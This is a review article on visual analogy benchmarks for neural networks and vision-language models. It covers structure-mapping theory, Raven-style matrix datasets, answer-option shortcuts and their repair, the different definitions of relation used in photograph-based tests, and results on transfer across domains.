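# Visual analogy benchmarks with synthetic and real-world images

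## What a visual analogy test asks, and why matrix puzzles were not enough

A visual analogy test is a puzzle made of pictures. Given pictures A, B and C, the solver must find a picture D such that A is to B as C is to D, written A:B::C:D. Human intelligence tests have long included such puzzles, and computer scientists took them up in the 1960s because solving one seems to require noticing that two unlike things share a structure. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes that ability as central to how people learn, solve problems and explain new ideas. It is less clear whether a program needs it to score well.

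In an easy case, A is a small white square, B is a large white square, and C is a small black triangle. The four options for D are a large black triangle, a large white square, a small black triangle standing on its point, and two small black triangles.

The psychologist Robert Sternberg proposed in 1977 that people solve such problems through encoding, inference, mapping, application and response. In encoding, they take in what each picture contains. In inference, they compare A with B, the source pair, and find that the size has increased while the shape and colour have stayed the same. In mapping, they match A with C, so that the triangle corresponds to the square. In application, they enlarge the triangle without changing its shape or colour, which completes the target pair, C and D. The response is the large black triangle.

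The other three options are distractors, wrong answers meant to tempt the solver. The white square is a copy of B and will attract anyone who matches by appearance. The upturned triangle keeps the right object but changes it in the wrong way. The two small triangles are the hardest to dismiss, since one could argue that the change from A to B covers more of the page, and two triangles cover more than one. Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, concede that a determined solver can find some reason for any option in such tests, and that the right answer is in practice the one with the simplest justification.

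The chance level, the score expected from blind guessing, is 25% with four options and 12.5% with eight. A solver that scores above it has picked up something, which may be the relation between A and B or a shortcut, a way of finding the answer without working out that relation.

### What carries over, and when the description gets made

Structure-mapping theory is the most influential account of what an analogy preserves. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, separates attributes, which describe one thing, such as LARGE(x), from relations, which connect two or more, such as COLLIDE(x, y). An analogy carries over relations rather than attributes. Someone told that the hydrogen atom is like the solar system concludes that the electron revolves around the nucleus as planets revolve around the sun, but not that the nucleus is yellow like the sun.

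Not every relation transfers either. The sun is more massive than a planet and also hotter, yet only the first fact transfers to the atom. Gentner explains this by saying that mass belongs to a connected system with attraction, distance and orbit, where changing one changes the others, while temperature is not part of that system. She calls this preference for connected relations systematicity. Overall resemblance matters little. The analogy 3:6::2:4 is no better than 3:6::200:400, although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200. Gentner uses the term "mere appearance match" for things that look alike but share no relations, such as a sunflower and the sun. A distractor that copies B relies on this kind of match.

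The distinction between attributes and relations is less clear than the notation suggests. Gentner notes that LARGE(x) implicitly means "large for its class", which is a comparison. Her theory treats it as an attribute because the standard of comparison lies outside the situation being described. Picture tests differ in what they count as an attribute and what they count as a relation.

Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, describe a program built on the theory, the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME). SME takes two descriptions, a source and a target, each a list of statements. It proposes matches between statements, discards inconsistent ones and combines the rest into a few overall mappings. Each thing may have only one counterpart, and if two statements match, the things they are about must match too. Gentner and Forbus (2025) still place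 these constraints at the core of the theory. SME turns source statements that have no counterpart into guesses about the target.

Matching begins only after somebody or something has written the descriptions. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) objected that perception cannot be separated from the rest of thought "even in principle", so no module could supply a matcher with ready-made representations. On their view, analogy is high-level perception, and what one sees in a thing depends on what one is comparing it with. Their model, Copycat, solves analogies between strings of letters, and its description of one string depends on the others in the problem. The square puzzle gives their view some support, because the square in picture A is small only by comparison with B, and nobody looking at A alone would record that.

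Forbus and colleagues agree that the two processes interact but deny that this makes them inseparable. Their example is PHINEAS, a program that learns physical theories. Given a hot brick in cold water and no theory of heat, it retrieves a case of flowing liquid, uses SME to align the two, and proposes a process of heat flow, which it then has to check and fill in. Comparison helps build the description here, but the matcher is still a separate part that can be studied alone. This seems a fair answer to the claim that the processes are inseparable in principle. It is a weaker answer for pictures, because PHINEAS started from a qualitative description of the brick and did not have to produce one from an image.

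This disagreement affects how researchers interpret a model's errors on image tests. Suppose the model picks the wrong D. On the structure-mapping view, a researcher can give it a correct description of the pictures, and if it then succeeds, the fault was in its perception. On the view of Chalmers and colleagues, however, a description good enough to help already contains part of the solution.

The best-known early program for these puzzles, Evans's ANALOGY from the 1960s, had to do both jobs. French (2002), in *The computational modeling of analogy making*, recounts that it took problems from high-school IQ tests and built a higher-level description of each geometric figure from a low-level one. It ran as two modules, one after the other, because the computer's memory was too small to hold the whole program, as Yang and Kunda (2023) report in *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive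 Matrices*.

### Raven's matrices and the first machine-made sets

When neural networks became the usual tool, most of the work went to a related puzzle, Raven's Progressive Matrices. John Raven devised the test in the 1930s to study the inheritance of intellectual disability. He needed a short, wordless test that he could give to adults and children in homes, schools and noisy workplaces. In the best-known format, a solver sees a three-by-three grid of drawings with the last one missing and chooses the drawing that completes it, usually from eight options. For example, the number of shapes may go up by one along each row, or each row may contain the same three shapes in a different order. Scores correlate strongly with scores on other intelligence tests, which made the matrices an obvious choice for testing machines.

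Raven drew his puzzles by hand, and the few dozen he made are too few to train a neural network. Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind wrote a program to generate puzzles, which they called Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM). The program first picks one to four rules. Each rule is a triple made up of a relation, a type of object (shape or line) and an attribute (size, type, colour, position or number). The relation can be a progression, a logical operation (AND, OR or XOR), or "consistent union", which means that every row has the same set of values. Only 29 triples are workable. The program then chooses attribute values that obey the rules, sets the remaining attributes, and draws the panels. The training set holds 1.2 million puzzles. Images generated from known parameters in this way are called synthetic, and their great advantage is that the designer knows exactly which rules each puzzle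 follows.

The best network in the 2018 paper, the Wild Relation Network (WReN), turned each panel into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the image inside the network. To judge candidate *k*, it took the embeddings of the eight given panels and of the candidate, compared them pair by pair with one learned function *g*, added up the results, and passed the sum through another learned function *f*:

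*s*ₖ = *f*( Σ *g*(*y*, *z*) ), summed over pairs of panels *y*, *z*.

The candidate with the highest score was the answer. WReN reached 62.6%, against 42.0% for ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. Many puzzles contained attributes that varied at random instead of following a rule. Barrett and colleagues call these attributes "distractors", which here does not mean the wrong options described above. On puzzles without these random attributes, WReN scored 78.3%.

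The more informative tests are those in which the researchers kept certain material out of training. They also trained a version of WReN to identify the relations, objects and attributes behind each puzzle.

| What is new in the test puzzles | WReN | WReN trained to name the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Only the particular puzzles | 62.6% | 76.9% |
| Colour or size values between those in training | 64.4% | 67.4% |
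| Familiar triples in new pairs | 41.9% | 56.3% |
| Familiar attributes in new pairs | 27.2% | 51.7% |
| Triples absent from training | 19.0% | 20.1% |
| Any rule on line type | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Any rule on shape colour | 12.5% | 13.0% |
| Colour or size values beyond the training range | 17.2% | 15.5% |

The rows may differ in difficulty, so small gaps between them mean little, but the large drops in the lower half do matter. A network trained without any rules on the colour of shapes scored 59.1% on new puzzles of the kind it had trained on, but exactly at chance on puzzles with such a rule. Its training had covered the same relations on other attributes, including the colour of lines. Barrett and colleagues remark that a person who could apply XOR to the colour of lines could almost certainly apply it to the colour of shapes. Naming the rules helped with new combinations of familiar material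 but hardly at all with unfamiliar material.

These scores no longer reflect what networks can do. *Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Multi-Layer Relation Networks* (Jahrens and Martinetz, 2020) reports 98.0% on PGM, using an extended relation network and a better training method. That result is hard to compare with human performance because Barrett and colleagues declined to give a human baseline. They reported only that in informal trials, experienced participants could score above 80% while newcomers often failed every question. Yang and Kunda conclude that a test so affected by practice looks more like a measure of learned skill than of the fresh reasoning Raven wanted to measure.

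### How RAVEN's options gave the answer away

PGM's layouts are monotonous, and in 2019 Zhang and colleagues released a more varied set, RAVEN, with seven spatial arrangements, such as a shape inside another shape or two shapes side by side. Its rules apply along the rows and govern number or position, type, size and colour all at once. Yang and Kunda explain that RAVEN's problem was its wrong options, each of which the generator made by changing a single attribute of the correct answer.

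The idea was sensible, since a solver who overlooks any one rule is left with several candidates. But suppose the correct answer is a large black triangle. Two wrong options change its size, two its colour and three its shape. Now count across all eight: six are large, six are black, five are triangles. Taking the most common value of each attribute gives a large black triangle, and the grid was never needed. (The puzzle with the squares leaks a little too. Three of its four options contain black triangles, so a guesser who has not seen A, B or C might well strike out the white square.)

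Networks learned this regularity without being told about it. Hu and colleagues and Benny and colleagues trained models on the options alone and, by Yang and Kunda's account, got accuracies from just over 70% to over 90%. Some models did better without the grid than with it. A high score on the original RAVEN is therefore almost no evidence of reasoning unless the researchers also report the same model's score without the grid. Barrett and colleagues had run that check on PGM, where a network given only the options scored 22.4%, well below WReN but above the 12.5% expected from guessing.

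Hu and colleagues kept RAVEN's grids but rebuilt the answer options to make Impartial-RAVEN (I-RAVEN). Their method picks three attributes of the correct answer and one alternative value for each, then uses every combination, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 options. If the attributes are size, colour and shape, for example, four options are large and four small, four black and four white, and four triangles and four squares, so picking the most common value of each attribute no longer reveals the answer. Benny and colleagues created RAVEN-FAIR, which starts with the correct answer and repeatedly adds an option by changing one attribute of an option already in the set. Yang and Kunda suspect that a clever guesser could still gain a little over many RAVEN-FAIR puzzles, because the correct answer tends to have the most near-copies. On both versions, the accuracy of models that saw only the options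 fell below 20%.

The repair also cast doubt on earlier results. In *A Review of Emerging Research Directions in Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2022) note that CoPINet, a network that had solved RAVEN almost perfectly, did much worse on I-RAVEN.

### From one domain to another, and from drawings to photographs

Even with fair options, a matrix is an odd test of analogy. Małkiński and Mańdziuk point out that the panels of a matrix usually come from the same domain, whereas the ability to make analogies shows best when a solver must take a rule from one domain and apply it in another. In the panel tests, a domain is the visual property that displays the rule, such as the colour of lines or the number of shapes. If the number of shapes goes up in the first two rows of a matrix, the rule in the third row will also apply to the number of shapes. The solver can continue the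 pattern without working out what "going up" would mean for another property. In Gentner's terms, this is nearer to literal similarity, where objects and relations both match, than to the analogy between the atom and the solar system.

PGM's harder tests require transfer from the training set to the test set, since they apply familiar relations to unfamiliar attributes. But each test puzzle still shows its rule in two complete rows, in the same domain as the answer. An analogy problem can require transfer between domains within a single question. The first large synthetic analogy dataset did this, for instance by showing OR on the positions of shapes and requiring OR on the types of lines.

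Even when the domain changes, the puzzles still consist of lines and simple shapes. Małkiński and Mańdziuk note that these puzzles do not depend on knowledge of the real world, and even assume that the solver is unfamiliar with the shapes. That is an advantage in an intelligence test, but it leaves out most of what people use analogy for. In 2018, Barrett and colleagues suggested extending the puzzles to natural images, for example by training a model on flying seagulls, flying sparrows and nesting seagulls, then testing it on nesting sparrows.

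Things in a photographed scene have roles. A dog carrying a stick and a woman carrying a suitcase share almost no visible features, but each scene contains a carrier and a thing carried, and swapping those roles would make a different scene out of the same objects. Some relations can't be seen in the picture and require outside knowledge. An egg is to a chick as an acorn is to an oak sapling, but a solver can't recognize this without knowing that chicks hatch from eggs and oaks grow from acorns. Photographs also contain incidental details, such as weather, camera angle and passersby, that a solver has to ignore.

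They also suit vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. The networks in the PGM experiments learned from over a million puzzles of the type they would later face, whereas a vision-language model has learned from a broad range of pictures and writing and can attempt an analogy from an instruction and perhaps an example or two. That is closer to how a person takes the test, but the question or something very like it may have been in the training data. Gentner's 2025 article describes a dispute over the same issue with text analogies. One study found that the language model GPT-3 did well on a set of analogy problems, and a later one found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did substantially worse than people on similar problems from outside their training data.

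World knowledge can itself become a shortcut. A model that has often seen acorns and oaks together may choose the sapling because it goes with the acorn, without using the source pair, the egg and the chick. Photographs also take away the control that made PGM useful. Nobody has a complete list of the properties in which two photographs differ, so the designer can't prove that the answer options are fair by counting how often properties such as large, black and triangular appear among them. Instead, the designer has to hide the source pair, run a model on what remains, and measure how far above chance it scores.

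## What the different tests count as a relation

Nearly all researchers who build visual analogy tests write A:B::C:D, but the single colon means different things in different tests. In one test it means that B is A turned upside down, and in another that A is the capital of B. At least seven kinds of relation are in use, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing which kind the designers intended.

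### Rules and steps

The relations in the panel tests are the closest to logical rules. *Learning to Make Analogies by Contrasting Abstract Relational Structure* (Hill, Santoro and colleagues, 2019) introduces a large synthetic set in which the source and the target can lie in different domains. The source is three panels rather than a pair, and the relation is a rule over ordered values, *r*(*v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃), where *r* is a progression, AND, OR or XOR. The target has two panels, and the solver must choose a third so that *r* holds there too. For example, if *r* is a progression, a source with one, two and three shapes can match a target whose lines are light grey, mid-grey and dark grey.

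A rule in PGM, the matrix set of Barrett and colleagues, specifies both a relation, such as progression, and what it applies to, such as the colour of the shapes. Hill and colleagues keep only the relation, so what progresses can change between source and target.

A relation can also be an equal step along a scale. Webb, Dulberg and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation*, use it in their Visual Analogy Extrapolation Challenge (VAEC), where every image is a green square that varies in size, brightness and position. If *f*(X) is the value of image X on one of these scales, the analogy holds when

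*f*(B) − *f*(A) = *f*(D) − *f*(C).

An equal ratio, *f*(B)/*f*(A) = *f*(D)/*f*(C), is a different relation from an equal difference, although the two are easy to confuse. Widths in VAEC rise in steps of two pixels, so squares 3 and 7 pixels wide can go with squares 11 and 15 pixels wide. The width more than doubles in the source pair but grows by only about a third in the target pair. Someone who judges size by proportion would look for a square about 26 pixels wide. The networks that Webb and colleagues tested had thousands of solved problems from which to learn to match differences rather than ratios. *KiVA* (Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues, 2024), a test based on research with young children, uses a ratio for size, with objects growing or shrinking by a factor of two.

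### Changes made to a picture

Other designers define the relation as a transformation *T* such that B = *T*(A) and D = *T*(C). *Deep Visual Analogy-Making* (Reed, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) sets the task this way for a network that had to produce the transformed picture. *VisAnalog* (Li, Chickering and colleagues, 2026) applies the definition to photographs, with *T* made up of one to four edits: zooming in, swapping two quarters of the picture, rotating it, flipping it, or shifting all its colours. For example, a street is to the same street upside down as an aeroplane is to the same aeroplane upside down. A computer can carry out any of these edits without identifying what the photograph shows.

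A substitution, by contrast, needs a description of the picture. *CARV* (Du, Zou and colleagues, 2026) treats an image as a list of properties with values, such as two bottles on a red table. A change is written (*p*, *v* → *v*′), meaning that property *p* goes from value *v* to value *v*′. The analogy holds when the changes from A to B are the same as those from C to D. If a wooden table turns red between A and B, a wooden chair should turn red between C and D.

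Substitution is the most common kind of relation in tests with photographs. *VISALOGY* (Sadeghi, Zitnick and Farhadi, 2015) labels each image with a category and a property. Its standard example is that a brown bear is to a white bear as a brown dog is to a white dog. *VASR* (Bitton, Yosef and colleagues, 2022) replaces properties with the roles in a scene, such as who is acting, what they are doing, and with which tool. If A shows a truck hauling a boat and B shows a truck hauling a tractor, C and D must also show a boat replaced by a tractor in the same role, but can otherwise look nothing like A and B.

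Substitutions have a weakness that steps and ratios lack, because the new value is already visible in B. A solver who sees a white bear and a brown dog can guess "white dog" without looking at A, which shows only that the colour changed. To apply an equal step, the solver has to know the starting value in A.

### Relations between concepts, and relations inside a picture

No edit to a photograph of Paris will turn it into a photograph of France. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, took a list of word analogies, such as Paris:France::London:UK and king:queen::man:woman, and collected photographs for each word. The relation here is semantic: it holds between what the pictures stand for. To test for it, they average a model's embeddings of all the photographs of a concept X into one vector, *v*(X), and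 define the analogy as

*v*(A) − *v*(B) = *v*(C) − *v*(D).

In practice, these tests accept an approximate match, the concept nearest to *v*(B) − *v*(A) + *v*(C). This definition describes a model's embeddings rather than the world. London is the capital of the UK whatever the vectors are, and the word list determines the right answer, not the equation.

The remaining kinds concern what is inside a picture. A correspondence between parts is a mapping *M* that pairs each part of one object with a part of another, preferably one to one. A good mapping pairs parts that look alike and preserves their arrangement, so if part *i* is above part *j* in the source, *M*(*i*) should be above *M*(*j*) in the target. Webb, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-shot visual reasoning through probabilistic analogical mapping*, use this definition for visiPAM, a model that can match the parts of a cat to those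 of a horse. They introduce the idea by asking where a tree's knee would be if it had one, which children can answer sensibly from the age of four. This definition is the closest of all to what the Structure-Mapping Engine computes, except that the descriptions come from images.

*Relational Visual Similarity* (Nguyen, Mo and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to whole images. It counts two images as relationally similar when the relations or functions among their elements correspond, even if the elements look different. For example, a row of matches at successive stages of burning counts as similar to a banana at successive stages of ripening, because both show something changing over time.

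*Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) defines a relation as a pattern inside a single image. Each image is a row of shapes, and the pattern records only which of them are the same and which differ. Small-large-small and large-small-large both have the pattern ABA, because the end shapes match in size and the middle one differs. The letters here stand for sizes, not for the images of an analogy. Colours are recorded in the same way, and the size and colour patterns together make up the relation. The solver sees two sample images with the same relation and decides which of two further images belongs with them. The relational match repeats the pattern with new objects, while the object match reuses objects from the samples but breaks the pattern.

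### One cup, two cups, three bottles

Suppose A shows one cup, B shows two cups and C shows three bottles. What should D show?

| Relation from A to B | Formula for the number in D | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution: "becomes two" | *n*(D) = *n*(B) | two bottles |
| Equal step: "add one" | *n*(D) = *n*(C) + *n*(B) − *n*(A) | four bottles |
| Equal ratio: "double" | *n*(D) = *n*(C) × *n*(B) / *n*(A) | six bottles |

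All three answers fit the source pair perfectly. (Under the strict definition of a substitution, "one becomes two" doesn't apply to three bottles, so the first row uses a looser version that keeps only the end value.) The pictures give no reason to prefer one answer over the others, so a test with a single correct answer needs some other basis for choosing it.

A test's designer can also decide which relations count. *VOILA* (Yilmaz, Patel et al., 2025), which uses generated images of people and animals doing things, allows substitutions of the subject and the action but not of the number. Numbers either stay the same or go up or down by a fixed amount, so the answer to a puzzle like the one with the cups would be four. When subtraction leaves zero or fewer, as it does if four animals become one and C shows two, VOILA treats the number as irrelevant and accepts any number in D. It does the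 same with the subject if A, B and C all show different subjects. VOILA has no answer options to steer the solver, and a model that doubled the number would lose the point even though doubling is a real relation.

KiVA avoids this ambiguity by starting both pairs from the same number. If one toy becomes two in the first pair, the second pair also starts with one object, so "becomes two", "add one" and "double" all give two. The correct answer is clear, but it doesn't show which rule the solver used. To find that out, Yiu and colleagues ask a separate verbal question about how the first pair changed. Their harder version, KiVA-adults, uses different starting numbers and includes multiplication and division among the possible rules, which makes the answer ambiguous again.

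KiVA's instructions narrow the possible relations somewhat by stating that the change involves size, orientation, number or colour. They ask which of three changes to a new object is the same as the one shown. This rules out interpreting the change as, say, cups being set out for guests. The instructions don't define when two changes in number are "the same", so the solver has to infer that from the options. If these include four bottles but neither two nor six, "add one" is the only rule left. Even then, a solver who had inferred doubling could reasonably choose "Doesn't apply", which KiVA also offers.

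Hill and colleagues use answer options in the opposite way. In their harder problems, every option is designed to complete the target by some rule, and only the source panels show which rule to use. Suppose the target panels contain a circle and a square, then a square and a triangle. AND gives a square, XOR gives a circle and a triangle, and OR gives all three shapes. A source of three panels also carries more information than a pair. One cup followed by two fits both adding one and doubling, but a third panel with three cups rules out doubling, and one with four rules out adding one.

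With photographs, designers mostly rely on filtering. Two photographs differ in many ways, and their labels may not mention the difference that a viewer notices. Bitton and colleagues give the example of two dog pictures whose labels differ only in the words "beagle" and "puppy", while a person would notice the leash and what the dogs are doing. To keep pairs with a single obvious difference, they remove pairs whose labels overlap in this way, pairs in which the changed object fills less than 2% of the picture, and pairs in which a label also fits the wrong picture, as when a tractor could pass for a trailer.

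Edited photographs can be ambiguous even though a computer made the edit and recorded it. This happens when two transformations give the same result on A but different results on C:

*T*₁(A) = *T*₂(A), but *T*₁(C) ≠ *T*₂(C).

If image A is left-right symmetric, rotating it by 180 degrees looks the same as flipping it top to bottom, but the two edits give different pictures when image C lacks this symmetry. Li and colleagues had annotators look for such ambiguities, and kept a problem only if two of them agreed that the source pair identified the transformation uniquely.

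More examples also help identify the relation. If a second source pair showed two plates becoming three, only "add one" would still fit. Nguyen and colleagues rely on this when they collect captions for their images. It is unclear which details matter in a single picture of a butterfly at several stages of flight, but the common pattern is obvious when the picture appears beside others with the same logic.

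Some researchers don't designate a correct answer. When Webb and colleagues asked people to match points on a chair to points on a horse, some matched the back of the chair to the horse's back and others matched it to the horse's head. Both answers are sensible, since the first goes by function or name and the second by position, so the researchers compared their model with people's placements. Minegishi and colleagues likewise treat neither the relational match nor the object match as objectively correct. They report how often a model prefers the relational match as a bias rather than as accuracy.

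### Whether a swap or a rotation is a relation at all

In Gentner's theory, a relation connects two or more things, and an analogy transfers relations but not the objects they connect. Several of these tests seem to do the reverse. In an example from VASR, image A shows a man swinging on a rope and B shows a monkey doing the same. C shows a man feeling cold, so D shows a monkey feeling cold. The change from man to monkey carries over, but the relation between the man and the rope does not. Rotation is even further from the theory, because it can be applied to any image, including one that shows no relation between objects.

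Bitton and colleagues make part of this objection to earlier tests built on simple image transformations or on properties such as colour. They argue that analogies between scenes are properly relational because a solver must understand the roles in each scene and how they fit together. This is truer of some problems than others. If a man who was pushing a cart is now pulling it, a relation between objects has changed. If only the man changes, a solver might get by with a list of what is in the picture. The distractors in VASR include scenes like C without the monkey and scenes with a monkey doing something else, but the designers did not set out to include scenes with the same participants in swapped roles, which would expose a solver that relies on such a list. Yilmaz and colleagues make the opposite complaint about VASR, that it emphasizes general understanding of images over "feature-based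 relationships".

Psychologists argued over a similar question in 2008. In *Analogy as relational priming*, Leech, Mareschal and Cooper proposed that relations between objects are best represented as transformations of those objects, and that analogy works by priming, in which meeting a relation once makes it easier to use again. On this account, an apple and a cut apple are related by cutting, and seeing one thing cut makes it easier to think of cutting the next. *Analogy is priming, but relations are not transformations* (2008), a reply, accepted a role for priming but denied that transformations can represent relations in general. In another reply, *Relational priming plays a supporting but not leading role in adult analogy-making*, Petrov (2008) argued more precisely that not all relations can be cast as functions.

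A test that defines relations as transformations excludes "fewer than", "next to" and "sibling of", because a transformation is a function, which gives one output for each input. If B has one more cup than A, the function "add one" turns A into B. A also has fewer items than B, but the relation "fewer than" doesn't give a single output. Three bottles are fewer than four, five or any larger number.

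French (2008) objected to another assumption in the proposal, that relations between objects are fixed whatever the context. The cups example also supports this objection. Whether the second cup was an addition or a doubling doesn't matter when C shows one bottle, but it does when C shows three.

Designers can reply that the relation they test holds between images, not between objects in an image. For any transformation *T*, let *R*(X, Y) mean that Y is the result of applying *T* to X. This *R* connects two things, as Gentner's notation requires, and it holds both for A and B and for C and D. Sadeghi and colleagues describe the task in nearly these terms, requiring C and D to be related in the same way as A and B. Li and colleagues explicitly define visual relations as deterministic transformations of image properties, and they call their task a narrow form of visual analogy.

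The reply is correct, but by the same reasoning any attribute can become a relation. For example, "white" becomes "Y is X made white". Gentner's theory also gives weight to systems of connected relations, like the one linking mass, attraction and orbit, whereas a single swap or rotation is only one relation. A solver who succeeds has noticed a difference between two images and reproduced it elsewhere, which may be difficult but isn't the same as seeing that an atom is organized like the solar system. Petrov argued that people can solve A:B::C:D problems without mapping structure, and that results on them therefore don't generalize to tasks that require it. Matching parts, or recognizing small-large-small in new shapes, comes closer to Gentner's sense of analogy, since those relations hold among the things in the picture.

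The table compares what each test counts as a relation and how similar its source and target are on the surface.

| Test | Images | Kind of relation | Answer format | Do source and target share surface features? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy panels, by Hill and colleagues | Synthetic | Rule over three ordered panels | Choose one of four panels | Not the ones that carry the rule, when the domain changes |
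| VAEC, by Webb and colleagues | Synthetic | Equal step on one scale | Choose one of seven images | Yes, every image is a green square |
| VISALOGY, by Sadeghi and colleagues | Photographs; rendered chairs | Substitution of one property | Rank a set of images | The property (brown, white), but not the category |
| VASR, by Bitton and colleagues | Photographs | Substitution in one role | Choose one of four photographs | The changed role; the rest may differ |
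| KiVA, by Yiu and colleagues | Rendered everyday objects | New colour, ratio for size, step for number, rotation or reflection | Choose one of three changes, or "Doesn't apply" | Different objects; same starting values, except in KiVA-adults |
| VOILA, by Yilmaz and colleagues | Generated | Substitution of subject or action; step for number | Describe or generate the missing image | Values that change by substitution are the same in both pairs |
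| CARV, by Du and colleagues | Edited photographs | One or more substitutions | Write a caption for the missing image | Often, since all scenes use a small set of items and furniture |
| VisAnalog, by Li and colleagues | Edited photographs | Transformation of the whole image | Answer a multiple-choice question about the hidden image | Not necessarily |
| VisLingA, by Gideoni and colleagues | Photographs, averaged for each concept | Semantic relation between concepts | Retrieve a concept by its embedding | Not necessarily |
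| Part matching, by Webb and colleagues | Photographs; 3D objects | Correspondence between parts | Label or mark the matching parts | Much for two horses, little for a chair and a horse |
| Relational similarity, by Nguyen and colleagues | Images from the web | Correspondence of relations inside two images | Retrieve a similar image | Not necessarily |
| Relational or object match, by Minegishi and colleagues | Synthetic | Pattern inside one image | Choose one of two images | The object match does; the relational match uses new objects |

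## Synthetic panels: applying a learned rule to new domains and new values

When a program draws the puzzles, the designer can control what appears in training and what appears only in the test. Hill and colleagues used this control to test whether a network can apply a rule in a domain where it has never had to apply it. A year later, Webb and colleagues tested whether a network can apply a rule to sizes, shades and positions outside the range used in training. Ordinary training gave poor results in both cases. Hill's team fixed this mainly by changing the wrong answer choices, and Webb's team by changing the network.

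### One problem, step by step

Each problem by Hill and colleagues has nine greyscale panels: three source panels, two target panels and four answer options. The generator picks one of four rules (XOR, OR, AND or progression), then a source domain and a target domain from a list of seven. Two domains concern lines (type and colour) and five concern shapes (type, colour, size, number and position). Each domain has ten values.

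Suppose the generator picks XOR, with shape type as the source domain and line colour as the target domain. XOR keeps whatever appears in exactly one of the first two panels. The three source panels might show a circle and a square, a square and a triangle, and a circle and a triangle. Line colour can be any of ten greys, numbered here from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). If the fourth panel has lines in greys 2 and 4, and the fifth has lines in greys 4 and 6, the right answer has lines in greys 2 and 6.

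The generator also sets the details that the rule doesn't specify. The source panels may contain lines, and the target panels may contain shapes, but their properties vary freely and are irrelevant to the rule. This brings the number of possible problems to around ten million. For each experiment, the researchers generated 600,000 problems for training, 10,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing.

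Some combinations are weak analogies. If both rows use the same domain and the same values, the answer is a copy of the third panel. If only the values differ, the solver applies the rule within one domain, as in a matrix. In the problem with shapes and greys, the solver has to transfer the rule from one domain to another.

### Wrong answers that follow a rule

If the wrong options use random values from the target domain, a solver who knows the four rules can find the answer without looking at the source. For example, the wrong options might show greys 1 and 9, grey 3 alone, and greys 5, 8 and 10. These look plausible, since all of them show lines in various greys. But a solver who tries each option after the fourth and fifth panels will find that only greys 2 and 6 complete any of the rules.

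The harder problems by Hill and colleagues, in which every option completes the target by some rule, remove this shortcut. In the example, the four options could be these:

| Greys in the option | Rule it completes, after greys 2 and 4, then 4 and 6 |
|---|---|
| 2 and 6 | XOR (the right answer) |
| 4 | AND |
| 2, 4 and 6 | OR |
| 6 and 8 | Progression, with each grey two steps darker |

The researchers call training on such options "learning analogies by contrasting abstract relational structure", or contrastive training for short. They took the idea from structure-mapping theory. If the options differ only in their relations, a network has to compare relations to tell them apart.

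A control network trained without the source panels reached 97% with random options but levelled off at 32% with contrasting options, where chance is 25%. A network that did receive the source panels and was trained on random options also scored 97% on its training problems, so seeing the source apparently did not help it. (RAVEN's options also leaked the answer, but through the frequency of properties rather than through rules.) The 32% suggests that even contrasting options reveal a little about the answer, but far too little to explain the scores below.

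### What carried over to new domains

The main network had a simple design, with nothing specific to analogy. A small convolutional network, the standard kind for images, turned each panel into an embedding. A recurrent network, which takes its inputs one after another, then received the embeddings of the three source panels, the two target panels and one option, and produced a score. The program scored every option this way and chose the one with the highest score.

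The researchers held back different material in different experiments. Seven domains make 49 ordered pairs, counting each domain paired with itself. In the first experiment they kept seven pairs for the test and trained on the other 42, so the network knew both domains in a test problem but had never gone from one to the other. In the second, they removed a target domain, line type or shape colour, from training altogether. For interpolation, they removed values 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 of every domain, and for extrapolation, values 6 to 10. (Strictly, value 1 also lies outside the remaining range.)

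The table gives accuracy on test problems with contrasting options and on those with random options. "Both" means the training mixed the two kinds.

| New in the test | Contrasting options: trained by contrast | Contrasting options: trained on random options | Contrasting options: both | Random options: trained by contrast | Random options: trained on random options | Random options: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
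| Pair of domains | 87% | 48% | 88% | 70% | 82% | 79% |
| Shape colour as target | 78% | 50% | 80% | 51% | 61% | 58% |
| Line type as target | 76% | 45% | 75% | 50% | 57% | 54% |
| Values between those in training | 93% | 45% | 89% | 65% | 89% | 87% |
| Values beyond those in training | 62% | 43% | 56% | 45% | 44% | 39% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix, and some differ from those in its main text. For new pairs of domains, the main text gives 83% against 58%. For new target domains, it gives about 60% for the network trained on random options, where the appendix gives 50% and 45%. The main text also lists the 62% on extrapolation as the score of a network trained on both kinds of problem, while the appendix lists it under contrastive training alone and gives 56% for the mixture. By either set of figures, networks trained with contrasting options did better on such problems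 than those trained on random options alone.

According to the appendix, contrastive training roughly doubled the score on interpolation and raised the score on new target domains by about 30 points. With shape colour held out of training, the network reached 78% on the analogy problems, which is striking because much more complex networks have done little or no better than chance on a similar test with matrices. WReN scored exactly at chance on matrices whose rule governed shape colour when its training included no such rule. *Advancing Generalization Across a Variety of Abstract Visual Reasoning Tasks* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2025) lists seven more recent networks, and the best of them scored 16.9% on that test, against a chance level of 12.5%.

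Contrasting options don't fully explain that result, because the network trained on random options still scored 50%, well above chance. The analogy format itself may have helped. A network trained on matrices can learn XOR on line colour and XOR on line type separately, since nothing requires it to connect them. In most of these analogies, the rule moves from one domain to another, which favours a representation of XOR that does not depend on the domain.

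The contrast-trained network did much worse when tested with random options, as the right-hand half of the table shows. Its interpolation score fell from 93% to 65%, well below that of the network that had learned a shortcut. A solver that works out the rule from the source and then applies it should find random options at least as easy as contrasting ones, since most random options fit no rule. The network had evidently learned to decide which of four rule-following options matched the source, and had never had to learn that an option following no rule is wrong. Training on both kinds of options recovered most of the loss. Hill and colleagues attribute the drop to how closely networks adapt to the exact kind of problem they train on. That seems right, but it also means that the 93% score measures how well the network chooses between four completions, rather than its ability to produce the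 right one.

### Other networks, and a look inside

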